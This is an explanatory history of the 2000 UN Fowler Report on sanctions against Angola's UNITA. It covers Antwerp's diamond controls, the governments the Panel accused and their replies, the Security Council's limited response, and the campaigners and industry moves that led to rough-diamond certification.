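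Importers usually had to record only a parcel's provenance, meaning the country it arrived from, so they could record an Angolan parcel shipped through Zambia or Switzerland as coming from there. A dealer in Antwerp could then mix it with properly declared diamonds or sell it to a manufacturer to polish. Declared provenance was also unreliable in South Africa, where someone imported 588 carats of diamonds in January 1999 and gave the source as the office of Togo's president. Togo has no diamond mines, and its government told the Mechanism that someone had misused the president's name.

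Belgium worried that dealers would move to another city if it tightened the rules. The Panel recognised this concern and accepted that the volume of imports and the ease of smuggling were partly beyond Belgium's control. It was more critical of the official response. A task force that the government and the Diamond High Council had set up in 1999 had never met, and spot checks on suspicious parcels had apparently found nothing.

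Belgium's ambassador, André Adam, disputed this in the Council's March debate, saying that existing controls had already led to the seizure of illegal diamonds and that Belgium had formed a new working group in January 2000. The Mechanism visited Belgium twice later that year and reported much more favourably. By then, officials were keeping a watchlist of 15 African countries and examining suspicious parcels. Either the Panel had been too harsh or Belgium had improved quickly after the criticism. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because the working group was only two months old when the report appeared.

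Antwerp's controls still had gaps that Belgium could not close alone. Diamonds already inside the European Union did not need a Belgian import licence, only a report for the trade statistics, and Britain was the largest source. Parcels of mixed or unknown origin still made up a large share of the trade, although the Belgian authorities found in a five-month study that the share was under 30 per cent. The Mechanism reported that Antwerp had imported rough diamonds worth $10 billion in 1999. That was more than the world's mines produced in a year, so many stones must have been counted more than once as dealers moved them between trading centres.

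The Panel had also studied Tel Aviv but published no findings about its controls. France's delegate asked for more information about markets other than Antwerp, which was reasonable because a dealer refused in one city could try another.

Even so, the Panel thought UNITA was finding it harder to sell diamonds and was getting less for them. It partly credited De Beers, which had stopped buying almost all Angolan stones in 1999, but described its evidence as anecdotal. Human Rights Watch welcomed the report but worried that an Israeli firm had taken De Beers' place in February 2000.

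### What the Panel recommended

The Panel made 39 recommendations, and numbers 13 to 18 concern diamonds. In recommendation 13, it proposed that anyone who could not show the legal origin of a rough diamond should forfeit it, along with related assets. This would have moved the burden of proof from customs to the dealer and applied to every rough diamond, whether or not anyone suspected it was Angolan.

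In recommendation 14, the Panel proposed that dealers who intentionally broke the sanctions lose their registration, face prosecution, and go on an industry blacklist that barred them from the trade worldwide. In recommendation 16, it asked countries with important diamond markets to make it a crime to deal in undeclared rough stones. Together these measures would have addressed Antwerp's grey market, where losing a voluntary registration meant little.

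In recommendation 15, the Panel asked the Belgian authorities and the diamond industry to work with the Sanctions Committee to keep UNITA's diamonds out of Antwerp. It also recommended periodic checks in India, Israel, Britain and the United States, so that dealers could not just move their business. In recommendation 18, it asked the industry to make its members obey the sanctions. This was optimistic, since the Panel had just described the industry as unable or unwilling to police itself.

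Recommendation 17, the most important for what came later, proposed a conference of experts to design controls on diamonds "from the source or origin to the bourses", the exchanges where dealers trade. The experts would look for ways to identify stones that had entered a trading centre without a customs declaration, and build a database of what diamonds from different places look like. Forfeiture could work fairly only if honest dealers had an accepted way to prove where their stones came from, and in most of the world they had none.

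Fowler had suggested in June 1999 that there be a certificate for every diamond-producing country, but the Panel did not recommend this. It was cautious partly because it shared other African producers' fear that measures against UNITA would damage an industry they depended on. It also did not say who should call the conference, when it should meet, or whether governments would have to accept the experts' proposals.

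## Which governments did the Fowler Report name, and what happened to them?

The Panel also named governments that had helped UNITA, and it accused two sitting presidents, Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo and Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso. When Fowler presented the report to the UN Security Council on 15 March 2000, he told delegates that the naming made everyone nervous because nobody had done it before, according to the Council's record. The Panel wanted the Council to punish these governments. The Council never did, although some of them changed their behaviour anyway.

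### What the Panel found, and how sure it was

The UN Security Council's Panel was much surer of some charges than of others.

| Government | What it did, according to the Panel | How sure the Panel was |
|---|---|---|
| Zaire, under Mobutu | Supplied arms papers and stored weapons in return for diamonds and cash | Firm, with first-hand testimony of the payments from more than one source |
| Togo, under Eyadéma | Supplied arms papers, held $5 million for Savimbi and issued passports | Firm, with direct testimony |
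| Burkina Faso, under Compaoré | Protected diamond sales, helped with fuel and issued passports | Firm |
| Burkina Faso, under Compaoré | Passed on imported weapons to UNITA | "Highly likely" |
| Rwanda | Protected diamond sales | Firm, but with few details of the evidence |
| Bulgaria | Was the source of most of the arms UNITA bought from 1997 | Evidence pointed there "overwhelmingly" |
| Congo-Brazzaville, under Pascal Lissouba | Helped with fuel and uniforms | Firm on fuel, with direct testimony on the uniforms |
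| Congo-Brazzaville, under Lissouba | Let UNITA hide weapons there | Credible but unconfirmed |
| Côte d'Ivoire, under Henri Konan Bédié | Held money for Savimbi and issued passports | Firm |
| Zambia | Protected UNITA's representatives | Firm in its conclusions, though some details were unconfirmed |
| Zambia | Helped UNITA to get fuel | Unable to say whether officials took part |
| Belgium | Failed to police diamond imports | Firm, but unsure whether Belgium was unable or unwilling |
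| South Africa | Was a place where UNITA sold diamonds | Firm that the government did not support the sales |
| Namibia | Was a place where UNITA smuggled diamonds and bought supplies | Believed the government did not know |

The arms papers were end-user certificates, in which a government assures an exporter that it is the final buyer of the weapons. UNITA could not lawfully buy weapons after 1993, so it needed certificates from a government, and Mobutu provided Zaire's. Karriça, the official who later took diamonds to Ouagadougou, passed the certificates to an arms broker known as Imad Kabir, who used them to buy weapons. Aircraft brought the weapons to Zaire, usually at night, and handlers bagged them to look like food or clothing.

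Savimbi did not trust Mobutu to stay in power, so in 1993 he sent Kallias to Togo to arrange a second source of certificates, and Eyadéma agreed. Togo would normally keep 20 per cent of the weapons it imported for UNITA, or take its share in cash. When Mobutu lost power in May 1997, Eyadéma became UNITA's main supplier of certificates. In October 1998 Savimbi refused to pay what Eyadéma asked, and Eyadéma held back a missile system that had already reached a Togolese airport.

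Compaoré was a closer friend of Savimbi, but he also received money. The Panel heard that Savimbi had contributed to Compaoré's election campaign and had twice helped his government meet urgent payments. According to Bandua, Compaoré agreed in February 1999 to help send UNITA three planeloads of diesel, totalling between 54,000 and 60,000 litres. This was a substantial amount for UNITA, which had less than 100,000 litres left the month before. The Panel had less evidence about weapons. It knew of arms flights from Eastern Europe to Burkina Faso, but the government did not let it inspect the airport at Bobo-Dioulasso.

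Rwanda was UNITA's enemy until August 1998, when Angola, Namibia and Zimbabwe intervened in the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and cut off two Rwandan battalions. The Panel wrote that Rwanda's vice-president, Paul Kagame, asked Savimbi to let them retreat into northern Angola, and that Savimbi agreed. Afterwards Rwanda let UNITA meet diamond buyers and arms brokers in Kigali, its capital. The Panel concluded that Rwandan authorities "at the highest levels" had broken the diamond ban. However, it named no witness to the Kigali sales and relied on others' reports for much of its account of the cooperation, so it stated its conclusion more firmly than its published evidence supported.

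Several sources linked Bulgaria to UNITA's weapons. The head of the control tower at Andulo said that arms flights came from Bulgaria, Bandua had seen the country named in the delivery papers, and a captured UNITA colonel described Bulgarian markings on ammunition boxes. Bulgaria told the Panel that it had issued 19 permits for arms exports to Togo since the start of 1997. For at least one of these sales, the buyer had hired Air Cess, an airline that the Panel linked to smuggling for UNITA. Bulgaria had also trained 40 "Zairian" soldiers on anti-aircraft missiles in 1996. The Panel suspected that they were from UNITA, whose trainees spoke Portuguese rather than French. This evidence did not prove that Bulgaria's government knew where the weapons were going, but the Panel accused it of selling them with little or no regard for their destination.

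In 1995 the government of Congo-Brazzaville helped Savimbi buy 10,000 uniforms. He said he wanted his soldiers to look smart when they demobilised, and this may have misled the government. The Panel also named both President Lissouba and his prime minister as having helped UNITA get fuel, which is harder to excuse. In Côte d'Ivoire, President Bédié was one of two friends Savimbi accused of stealing his cash, and Ivorian support declined after they fell out.

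Zambia is the hardest case to classify. The Panel confirmed that the head of Zambian intelligence was in regular contact with a UNITA official who traded diamonds, and that very senior officials had received UNITA's vice-president in August 1999. It found some allegations against Zambian officials credible but said they needed further investigation. It also cleared Zambia over an attempt to buy weapons in Eastern Europe with forged Zambian end-user certificates. The Panel had no evidence that any Zambian was involved.

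The evidence against South Africa's government was weaker still. Several sources said UNITA's vice-president had bought an anti-aircraft battery on a visit to the country in August 1999. The government acknowledged the visit but said he had not been its guest and that it had found no trace of a sale. UNITA officials claimed that South African officials had received them, which the sanctions forbade, but the Panel did not confirm this.

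The Panel also found that UNITA kept unofficial offices in the United States, France, Belgium, Portugal, Switzerland and South Africa, which the host governments knew about but did not directly support. The United States and France could veto any penalty the Council considered.

### Fowler's case for naming

Fowler told the Council that many people he met on his travels thought the sanctions were a political gesture. States and traders broke them because they expected no consequences. But Savimbi had taken the sanctions seriously and built several overlapping supply networks to get round them. Fowler argued that Savimbi's suppliers could not have kept him armed without the active support of some governments, so a report that left out those governments would have missed an important part of the explanation.

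Some evidence suggested that exposure was already working. Former UNITA officers said that from the summer of 1999 it had become harder to find suppliers willing to risk publicity, and that those who remained charged more. But they said Savimbi still believed he could buy what he needed, and Fowler expected cheaper suppliers to return if attention moved elsewhere.

Peter Hain, the British minister for Africa, welcomed the naming but said it was not enough, and asked for mandatory resolutions. The Dutch delegate expected publication alone to make a difference. Tunisia would have preferred the Panel to wait to name heads of state until it had irrefutable evidence and had heard their side. The American delegate, speaking also for Portugal and Russia, said the report's picture of international support for UNITA largely matched their own information. Their agreement was useful because the three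 governments had their own reasons to follow the war closely and did not depend on Fowler's witnesses.

### How the accused governments replied

The UN Security Council's *4113th Meeting (Resumption 1)* (2000) records the accused governments' replies in the afternoon. Burkina Faso, Togo, Rwanda and Bulgaria rejected the charges against them. South Africa acknowledged that some of its citizens had undermined the sanctions and promised to act against those citizens. Zambia said it needed more time to study the report.

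Togo accused the Panel of treating gossip as fact. The Panel's standard of proof is a reasonable answer to that charge, as far as anyone can judge without seeing its sources. But the standard doesn't address the complaint, made by both Togo and France, about missing dates.

The missing dates matter much more for some charges than for others. Kallias gave Eyadéma his packet of diamonds about five years before the diamond ban, so the gift did not break it. But supplying UNITA with arms had been illegal since September 1993, and on the Panel's account Togo became the main source of certificates after May 1997. Compaoré broke no rule by sealing a friendship with Savimbi in 1995, but helping with fuel in 1999 would have broken the sanctions in force since 1993. Rwanda could not use timing as a defence, since its alleged help began a month after the diamond ban took effect.

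Rwanda's delegate denied that his government had ever been in contact with Savimbi. He agreed that Rwandan troops had left through Angola but said this did not mean there was a pact. If UNITA held the area, as the Panel said, two battalions probably needed its consent to cross. That makes some contact likely, but it does not show that Rwanda protected diamond sales in Kigali.

The complaints about procedure were stronger. Burkina Faso's delegate said he had received the report only the evening before. His government had asked the Panel to visit in January, because its ministers would be at a regional summit in Togo in December, but the experts came in December anyway. They met officials in Ouagadougou who could not answer their questions, then met the foreign minister in Togo, where he could not arrange an airport inspection. Togo described a similar mix-up over dates. But Burkina Faso could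 still have sent information in writing, as Fowler had suggested, and its delegate did not claim that it had.

Even so, the Panel should have shown the accused its main charges before publishing them. Several witnesses can agree on something that the accused could easily disprove, as the mistake over Ronnie De Decker later showed. Someone had also leaked parts of the report to the press. Fowler apologised for the leak and said no Canadian was responsible.

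Burkina Faso also complained that the report concentrated on three French-speaking African countries thousands of kilometres from the war. The Panel had denied any linguistic pattern, and its criticism of Belgium and Bulgaria shows that it did not look only at Africa. The Panel's standard of proof may still have skewed which governments it named. It named leaders only where it had direct evidence, and its best witnesses knew most about the countries where they had worked. Kallias, for example, had represented UNITA in Togo and been its deputy representative in Zaire. A government whose UNITA contacts had not defected was more likely to stay out of the report.

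Bulgaria defended itself mainly on legal grounds. Its delegate said that Togo was under no arms embargo, that its defence ministry had supplied genuine certificates, and that the training in 1996 took place under an agreement with Zaire. He added that the deal with the forged Zambian papers had been cancelled, and that the weapons were still in a Bulgarian warehouse, where anyone could inspect them. More witnesses to the flights could not show what officials in Sofia believed, so the Panel's standard of proof does not settle whether Bulgaria knew UNITA was involved. But 19 permits in about three years for a country as small as Togo should have made those officials suspicious.

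He also argued that Bulgaria had answered the Panel's questions and the Panel had used the answers against it, while governments that supplied less information received less attention. This is a difficulty with naming governments, because a panel without the power to demand documents depends on governments to provide them, and it may get fewer next time if it criticises those that cooperate.

Belgium's ambassador had a fair complaint about the report's omissions. He said Belgium was the only EU country that required licences to import and export diamonds, and that importers and exporters had to register with a government office in Antwerp. The Panel had mentioned only voluntary registration with the industry body. He was less fair in quoting the Panel's conclusion about Belgium's "unwillingness" to police smuggling without the preceding words "inability or".

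Namibia, a member of the Council, had not answered the Panel's request for information about suspected UNITA officials. Its delegate admitted that it had failed to send its findings in time, and said that none of the people on the list lived in Namibia. The Panel had also criticised Morocco for not freezing money that Savimbi sent there in 1995. Morocco's delegate said UNITA's representative had spent it all before the sanctions began, and Fowler thanked him for the information.

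### The penalties the Panel proposed

In recommendation 1, the Panel proposed sanctions on leaders and governments that had deliberately helped UNITA get weapons. It suggested a three-year ban on arms sales to those countries, followed by three years of "international probation", which it did not define. Besides punishing those countries, the ban would have made a Togolese end-user certificate useless to UNITA, because nobody could lawfully have sold weapons to Togo. It would have had little effect on Bulgaria, because Bulgaria was selling weapons, not buying them.

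Under recommendation 22, other states could withdraw special travel and diplomatic privileges from countries that had given passports to UNITA's officials, and could require visas from those countries' citizens. The visa rule would have affected travellers who had nothing to do with UNITA. The blacklist of diamond dealers in recommendation 14 was more precise, and the Panel suggested that countries with diamond markets also refuse those dealers entry.

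In recommendation 37, the Panel proposed penalties that would hurt a country's prestige. The Council would formally declare the country a sanctions breaker, and the UN would hold no conferences there until it complied. UN members would be discouraged from backing its nationals for senior UN posts, and other international organisations would be discouraged from meeting there or choosing it as their chair. This last proposal was clearly relevant to Togo, since the Organization of African Unity held its summit in the capital, Lomé, in July 2000, and Eyadéma became its chairman.

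Three of the leaders the Panel accused had already lost power, Mobutu and Lissouba in 1997 and Bédié in December 1999, so imposing these penalties on their countries would have punished their successors. The obvious targets were Togo, Burkina Faso and Rwanda.

Namibia and Angola wanted the Council to act against governments that had helped UNITA. France's delegate said that sanctions on other states might not work and would increase the number of sanctions regimes. He wanted the Sanctions Committee to hear the accused first.

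### What the Council did

On 18 April 2000 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1295, which contained no penalties for governments. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Votes to Tighten Sanctions Against UNITA* (2000), the Council said it was ready to consider "appropriate action" against states it found had broken the sanctions. It set itself a deadline of 18 November for an initial decision.

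Fowler described this as a seven-month process. The Council would use the Panel's report, the governments' own information and the findings of the new Monitoring Mechanism to decide who had broken the sanctions. Meanwhile, governments could answer the charges and stop any violations. This met the objection that the accused had not had a proper hearing, and it gave them a reason to comply before November. But the Council had also set UNITA a deadline in 1998 and hoped the threat would be enough.

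Most of the resolution's advice to governments was also mild. The Council encouraged them to check where exported weapons were going and to regulate arms brokers, and it urged them to make breaking the sanctions a crime. Hain had asked for a series of mandatory measures, but very little in the resolution was mandatory.

The Monitoring Mechanism started work in July and published its final report in December, a month after the deadline. It concluded that most of the Togolese end-user certificates Bulgaria had accepted were forgeries. This undermined both the claim that Eyadéma had personally supplied the papers for each shipment and Bulgaria's defence that the papers were genuine. The Panel had been right that weapons were reaching UNITA from Bulgaria under Togo's name, but too quick to assume that Togo's government had issued every certificate.

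The Council never imposed sanctions on any government for helping UNITA, although it did punish Liberia in 2001 for helping rebels elsewhere. France's reservations and the mistakes in the Panel's evidence probably both made penalties harder to agree on, and penalties seemed less urgent because UNITA was losing the war. The Council kept the Mechanism going until December 2002, when it ended the sanctions on UNITA itself, ten months after Savimbi's death.

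### What changed without penalties

Belgium changed the most. Its ambassador said in the March debate that the working group formed in January had met five times and decided on stricter customs checks and a certification system with Angola. Customs officers and prosecutors were investigating several suspected dealers, and the government was drafting a law on diamond crimes committed abroad. Belgium's foreign minister was in Luanda on the day of the debate. The government had announced its latest measures on 3 March, a week before Fowler sent the report to the Council.

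The timing suggests that Belgium acted partly because it expected criticism. The Panel had visited Brussels and Antwerp, so officials knew what it was asking about. Campaigners were also putting pressure on the diamond trade, and their influence cannot be separated from the Panel's. Belgium had reason to respond because it had a large legal diamond industry to protect, and it could do so by changing its own import rules.

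Bulgaria also had something to lose, because the Panel had backed Fowler's proposal that NATO and the European Union consider compliance with UN sanctions when they assessed new members. For a country that wanted to join, this may have been a more credible threat than an arms embargo. Bulgaria told the Council that it was bringing its export rules closer to the European Union's and would amend its arms trade law in the first half of 2000.

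The evidence for the African governments is weaker. Togo said that in the week before the debate it had let an Angolan delegation visit suspected sites. The Panel noticed less sanctions-breaking from Zambia, but linked this to Angola's thinly veiled threats of retaliation. Force also seems to have deterred the airlines. The control tower chief at Andulo said far fewer planes came after Angolan troops seized one in mid-1999, several months before the Panel named anyone.

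The Panel's criticism of the diamond markets had a more direct result. In resolution 1295, the Council welcomed the Panel's proposal for a conference of experts and South Africa's plan to host one that year. Belgium had already told the Council it would take part.

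## Why did the diamond industry come to want controls?

When the UN banned UNITA's diamonds in 1998, a De Beers official said the ban would probably not have much effect, because a diamond's origin was so hard to trace. The American jewellery trade magazine JCK reported the remark in early 2000, in *The Fight Over 'Dirty Diamonds'*. After the ban, a few small campaign groups persuaded journalists, and then politicians, to connect diamond rings with African wars. By July 2000, the world associations of diamond dealers and manufacturers had endorsed a certificate for every rough diamond.

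### The case against De Beers and Belgium

Global Witness had a staff of six, according to Michelle's article *Global Witness Is Watching* for the trade publisher Rapaport. It had made its name by investigating the timber trade that funded the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Its best evidence for *A Rough Trade* came from De Beers' annual reports. Besides boasting about buying Angolan stones in 1992, the chairman reported that De Beers had bought about two-thirds of Angola's increased output on the open market in 1995, and that such purchases had reached record levels in 1996, largely because of Angola. UNITA was then mining about two-thirds of the country's diamonds.

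This showed that De Beers had bought Angolan diamonds on a large scale while UNITA was producing most of them. It did not show that De Beers had dealt with UNITA, and Global Witness did not claim that it had. Global Witness's closest evidence was a 1993 *Guardian* article in which a dealer in Zaire, near the Angolan border, described Angolans in uniform bringing stones to sell. The dealer said these stones all ended up with De Beers. A De Beers spokesman replied that its buying offices were open to anyone and that it had no arrangement with UNITA.

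In one passage, Global Witness overstated how many Angolan diamonds De Beers bought. It wrote that Angola had supplied the company with about $1 billion of rough diamonds in both 1996 and 1997, about 20 per cent of its sales. But $1 billion was roughly Angola's whole output, and De Beers was buying about two-thirds of that, which would be 14 to 17 per cent of its 1996 sales. *The Economist*, which Global Witness also quoted, put the purchases at $520 million a year, or about 11 per cent of sales. Even the lowest figure made it hard for De Beers to argue that Angolan stones were too few to notice.

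Belgium had still not told the UN how it was applying the ban when the report went to press, five months after the ban began. Experts at Antwerp's Diamond Office checked every parcel that entered or left the country, but normally only ten were on duty, and in 1995 they handled an average of 312 parcels a day. Global Witness thought they were generalists who could not recognise Angolan stones that an importer had declared as coming from elsewhere. It also thought Belgium had little reason to check more closely, because the diamond trade was so important to the economy that the government gave it generous tax exemptions.

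Global Witness investigators went to Zambia, which mines almost no diamonds, to find out how smugglers got their papers. A permit to hold and export gemstones cost about $100. The Geological Survey then valued the stones, and the mines ministry cleared them for export. A senior official at the Survey told the investigators, "Basically all diamonds here are Angolan." A year later, the UN's Panel of Experts could not confirm reports of smuggling through Zambia, so this evidence depends on Global Witness and the people it interviewed, most of whom it did not name.

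Global Witness asked the Security Council to require certificates of origin for all traded diamonds and have independent experts check them. Fowler raised a similar idea six months later. Global Witness also wanted De Beers to expel any sightholder who dealt in UNITA's stones and to say publicly what it had changed since the ban. It conceded it was too early to judge whether the company was complying.

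De Beers replied on 15 December 1998 that it supported the letter and spirit of the UN resolution and that its buyers refused diamonds without certificates. The next day Global Witness asked how many diamonds they had refused, what the stones were worth and where this had happened. The questions were reasonable, since De Beers followed the open market closely. Andrew Bone, De Beers' public affairs manager, later called Global Witness's report, *A Rough Trade*, good but biased, and complained that the group had not been very interested in the company's side (Espelund 2002, *Blood Out of a Stone*). But Global Witness had met two De Beers employees two weeks before publishing. The employees said the stones might as well have come from the moon, which harmed the company more than saying nothing would have.

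### How the campaign reached shoppers

On 3 October 1999, Global Witness and three other European organisations launched a consumer campaign called Fatal Transactions. The others were Medico International, a German group that had helped to found the campaign against landmines, and two Dutch organisations, Novib and the Netherlands Institute for Southern Africa. The four organisations wanted shoppers to ask companies such as De Beers what they would do to keep rebel armies' diamonds off the market, according to Fatal Transactions' *Campaign launched on diamond trade* (1999). Jung, a founding member of the campaign, recalls in *10 Years of Fatal Transactions* that one of its first press releases also called on De Beers to work for an independent board that would certify rough diamonds.

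The campaigners sent fashion editors and other journalists a fake diamond ring, with a card that called the trade "a lethal dinosaur that places profits over people". Newspapers and television in Britain and the United States took up the story. The *New York Post* ran the headline "Dirty Diamonds" with a photograph of a four-year-old boy whose arms had been cut off by rebels in Sierra Leone. JCK reported that De Beers' American advertising agency sent 10,000 jewellers a fact sheet on coping with bad publicity.

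In January 2000, Partnership Africa Canada, a coalition of Canadian and African organisations, published *The Heart of the Matter* (Smillie, Gberie and Hazleton, 2000), a study of Sierra Leone's war. The study began with a small group in Ottawa who had been raising money for the country. Ian Smillie told Asia Research News that Adrian Labor, a Sierra Leonean-Canadian, convinced the group that the conflict would never end until somebody dealt with the diamonds. *The Heart of the Matter* argued that the fighters may not have been trying to win the war, which gave them cover for profitable crime, mainly involving diamonds. It put the number of deaths since 1991 at more than 75,000, while Fatal Transactions had given 50,000.

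Smillie and his co-authors thought it "virtually inconceivable" that De Beers was not buying smuggled Sierra Leonean diamonds in one way or another. They pointed to a De Beers buying office in Guinea and a trading company in Liberia, both neighbours of Sierra Leone. De Beers then told them it had closed these offices some time before, and they printed a correction. This left only their more general argument that a company trying to buy up loose supplies worldwide was bound to pick up some of Sierra Leone's.

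The study's case against De Beers mattered less than its detailed account of a second rebel army funded by diamonds, this one in Sierra Leone. Fatal Transactions had named Sierra Leone and Liberia at its launch, but most of the attention was still on Angola, and the trade could hope that a better Angolan certificate, or UNITA's defeat, would end the matter. The study made that outcome much less likely. Sierra Leone's war also produced pictures that jewellers could not explain away. On 3 February 2000, CNN broadcast *Cry Freetown*, a documentary about the war's victims, and the World Diamond Council's *The 20-Year Journey of the Architect of the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, the industry's own history, treats the broadcast as a turning point.

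### Why campaigners did not call a boycott

De Beers' chairman, Nicky Oppenheimer, told a business forum in South Africa that damaging the diamond market would not be enough to deprive the warlords of their money and would bring poverty to well-run African countries and to the cutting centres of India. Nelson Mandela warned that a boycott could make the economies of Botswana and Namibia collapse.

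Oppenheimer had an interest in making this argument, since De Beers mined diamonds in partnership with both governments. But the campaigners had accepted its main point from the start. At the launch, they described Fatal Transactions as "not anti-diamond" but "anti-war", and named Botswana, Namibia and South Africa as countries where diamonds had paid for growth and stability. Jung also gives Botswana as the reason the campaign never called for a general boycott. Alex Yearsley of Global Witness did reject the charge that the publicity itself was hurting Africans. He claimed that Oppenheimer's plan to automate plants in Botswana would put more people there out of work than the campaign ever could.

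The reason seems sincere, and it was a good one. Most diamonds came from legal mines, so a general boycott would have mainly hurt countries that had done nothing wrong. It would also have turned southern African governments against the campaigners, who needed those governments' help to get export controls.

The diamond trade had reason to fear a boycott even if Global Witness did not call for one, because shoppers could easily have started one themselves. The BBC's report of the campaign's launch, *Diamonds Targeted by Peace Campaign* (Standley, 1999), said that campaigners were urging people not to buy diamonds from African countries where the stones were funding wars. Jewellers could not say which country a polished diamond came from, so anyone who took this advice seriously would have had to stop buying diamonds altogether. Standley compared the campaign to the one against fur, and Global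 Witness had already asked leading fashion models to take part, as they had against fur coats.

Botswana and Namibia also had a reason to want controls. If shoppers could not tell their diamonds from UNITA's, both countries would suffer for UNITA's war, and a certificate was the obvious way to distinguish the diamonds. Jung wonders whether the campaigners were too cautious. Fatal Transactions put more effort into research, lobbying and talks with the industry than into mobilising the public, and she thinks public pressure like that behind the landmine treaty might have produced a stronger agreement.

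### Was it 4 per cent of the trade or 20?

The two sides gave very different figures for the share of diamonds that had paid for war, partly because they were counting different things. In early 2000, De Beers put it at 1.5 per cent of the world's supply by value. It counted only UNITA's sales in 1999, which it estimated at $100 million, arguing that Sierra Leone, Liberia and Congo had ceasefires. Global Witness replied that there was still fighting in all three. The UN's investigators considered even $150 million an underestimate of UNITA's sales. De Beers later put conflict diamonds as a whole at 3.7 per cent, and JCK's *Conflict Diamond Issue* gives the industry's estimate as 4 per cent. World production was worth $6.7 billion in 1998, so those two shares come to about $250 million to $270 million a year.

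Global Witness claimed that "20% of diamond jewelry on sale has been through the hands of combatants". This figure describes jewelry in shops, which would include stones from earlier years, when UNITA was selling far more. By October 2002 the campaigners were using the number differently. *World Diamond Cop-Out* (2002), a joint press release by Global Witness, ActionAid and Amnesty International, gives 20 per cent as the share of diamonds that were illicitly traded, and says that only some of these bought weapons for rebels. Illicit trade can include stones stolen from a mine or smuggled to avoid tax, with no rebel army involved.

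The campaigners' own estimates of rebel income do not add up to 20 per cent either. Global Witness put UNITA's revenue at $700 million in its best years, and Fatal Transactions put illegal exports from Sierra Leone at $200 million a year. Together these equal about 13 per cent of the value of world production in 1998. With Global Witness's estimate for UNITA in 1998, $200 million, the total falls to 6 per cent. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because rebels often took only part of the value of the stones mined under their control. So the industry's figure of 4 per cent was plausible for the end of the decade, though perhaps slightly low. It would have been far too low for 1996, when De Beers was reporting record purchases.

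Neither figure mattered much to a shopper who could not tell whether a particular ring was among the 4 per cent. Smillie and his co-authors valued the diamond jewellery sold in 1998 at close to $50 billion. A 1 per cent fall in those sales would have cost jewellers about $500 million, nearly twice the industry's own estimate of the yearly value of all conflict diamonds.

A diamond's price also depends heavily on what people believe about it. De Beers was spending nearly $200 million a year to advertise diamonds as a sign of love, and it held a stock of unsold stones worth billions of dollars, which would lose value if the advertising stopped working. By April 2000, some analysts were advising investors to sell De Beers shares because of the campaign against conflict diamonds, according to a German newspaper report that Jung cites.

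There is little sign that shoppers turned away from diamonds. They spent $57.6 billion on diamond jewellery in 2000, well above the 1998 total, according to trade figures that Smillie later published. The industry was reacting to what might happen. Its leaders had seen the campaign against fur and could not know whether the campaign against conflict diamonds would have the same effect.

### How the industry changed its position

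In October 1999, as Fatal Transactions was holding its first press events, De Beers announced that its offices around the world would stop buying Angolan diamonds. It would also withdraw from all buying operations in Angola and review those in Congo and Guinea. The decision went beyond the UN ban because it also covered certified stones. Fowler praised it, but Global Witness called it a small step and asked what controls De Beers would use to keep out diamonds from other rebel armies.

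Bone told Espelund that by October 1999 De Beers had indisputable evidence that Angola's certificates were not wholly reliable. That was true, but Global Witness had listed their faults ten months earlier, and Fowler had been pressing De Beers since May. The campaign probably explains why De Beers acted in October, while the certificates' faults gave it a respectable reason.

The decision cost De Beers less than it would have three years earlier. Angola's output had fallen since 1996, and in May 1998 the company's managing director expected it to fall further. De Beers would also have had to stop buying there in January 2000, when ASCorp became the only legal buyer.

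Antwerp's Diamond High Council was meanwhile trying to answer Fowler's request for help with the sanctions. It gave the job to Mark Van Bockstael, a geologist who ran its gemology institute. He first looked for a scientific way to identify Angolan stones, but after about three months he concluded there would be no quick solution. Rivers had washed diamonds from northern Angola into Congo, so stones from the two sides of the border were virtually identical.

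Instead, from September 1999 he worked with officials in Luanda on a certificate that would be harder to forge, which Angola introduced in December. When a parcel reached Antwerp, officials there sent a confirmation back to Angola so that the two countries could compare their export and import records. This account comes from the World Diamond Council twenty years later and presents the industry favorably. The UN Panel was less impressed by Antwerp's efforts in the same months. But the confirmation was an improvement, because a forged certificate would now leave a mismatch between the two sets of records.

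The wider trade committed itself to controls at the World Diamond Congress in Antwerp in July 2000, two months after the meeting in Kimberley. The Security Council had just banned rough diamonds from Sierra Leone until its government had a working certificate system. The congress was usually a private meeting of the World Federation of Diamond Bourses, which represents the exchanges, and the International Diamond Manufacturers Association. This time ministers, ambassadors, campaigners and television crews also attended, and Fowler gave a speech. The two associations endorsed certificates for all rough diamonds and created the World Diamond Council to represent the industry on the issue, led by Eli Izhakoff, a former president of the federation.

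Campaigners wanted a faster response for Sierra Leone. On 19 July, in a joint statement published by Global Witness (2000), they asked the industry for emergency action against diamonds that the rebels were sending out through Liberia, and said they wanted to continue the "constructive dialogue". Within two months the new Council had its own proposal for import and export controls, which it took into the talks with governments.

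### Pressure from the US Congress

American politicians gave the industry another reason to want controls. Tony Hall, a Democratic congressman from Ohio, introduced a bill that would have required every diamond sold to come with a clear statement of the country where it was mined. Most industry groups considered the bill impractical and did not expect it to pass. Yearsley thought Hall mainly wanted to stimulate debate, and Hall himself said he was open to suggestions.

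Even so, the bill showed jewellers what they might face if they offered nothing themselves. Hall's plan would have required shops to vouch for the origin of polished stones, which nobody could determine by examining the stones. Certificates for rough diamonds were clearly better for retailers, because they put the burden on exporters and customs services, much earlier in the trade, rather than on shops.

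The State Department also called in industry leaders for a briefing. Officials suggested bathing rough diamonds in a chemical that could be detected later, and paying for research into the diamonds' origin. The industry had mixed reactions to both ideas, but was more enthusiastic about a crackdown on the ten or so diamond companies still doing business in Angola, which no longer included De Beers.

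The pressure continued after the industry endorsed certificates. After the Antwerp congress, the industry fell out with Hall and several American organisations over what a US law should contain and how long the certificates were taking. Hall, Amnesty International USA and the Christian aid group World Vision announced leafleting and demonstrations at major retailers such as Tiffany. JCK reports that the groups too stopped short of a boycott, to protect countries that depended on legal diamonds, and that the industry expected to lose sales anyway.

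### Did controls suit De Beers?

De Beers arguably had commercial reasons to want controls, regardless of the campaigners. It kept prices up by limiting supply, and Angola's diggers had made that expensive for years. In its 1991 annual report, the company complained that unlicensed digging and theft in Angola were weakening the market. The following year, a surge of Angolan stones helped push demand for De Beers' own diamonds below its forecast, and the company had to restrict sales while buying up the surplus. When war and the rainy season cut the flow in early 1993, the chairman gave the scarcity of Angolan diamonds as a main reason for very good sales. A certificate that kept such stones off the market would save De Beers the hundreds of millions of dollars a year it had been spending to do so itself.

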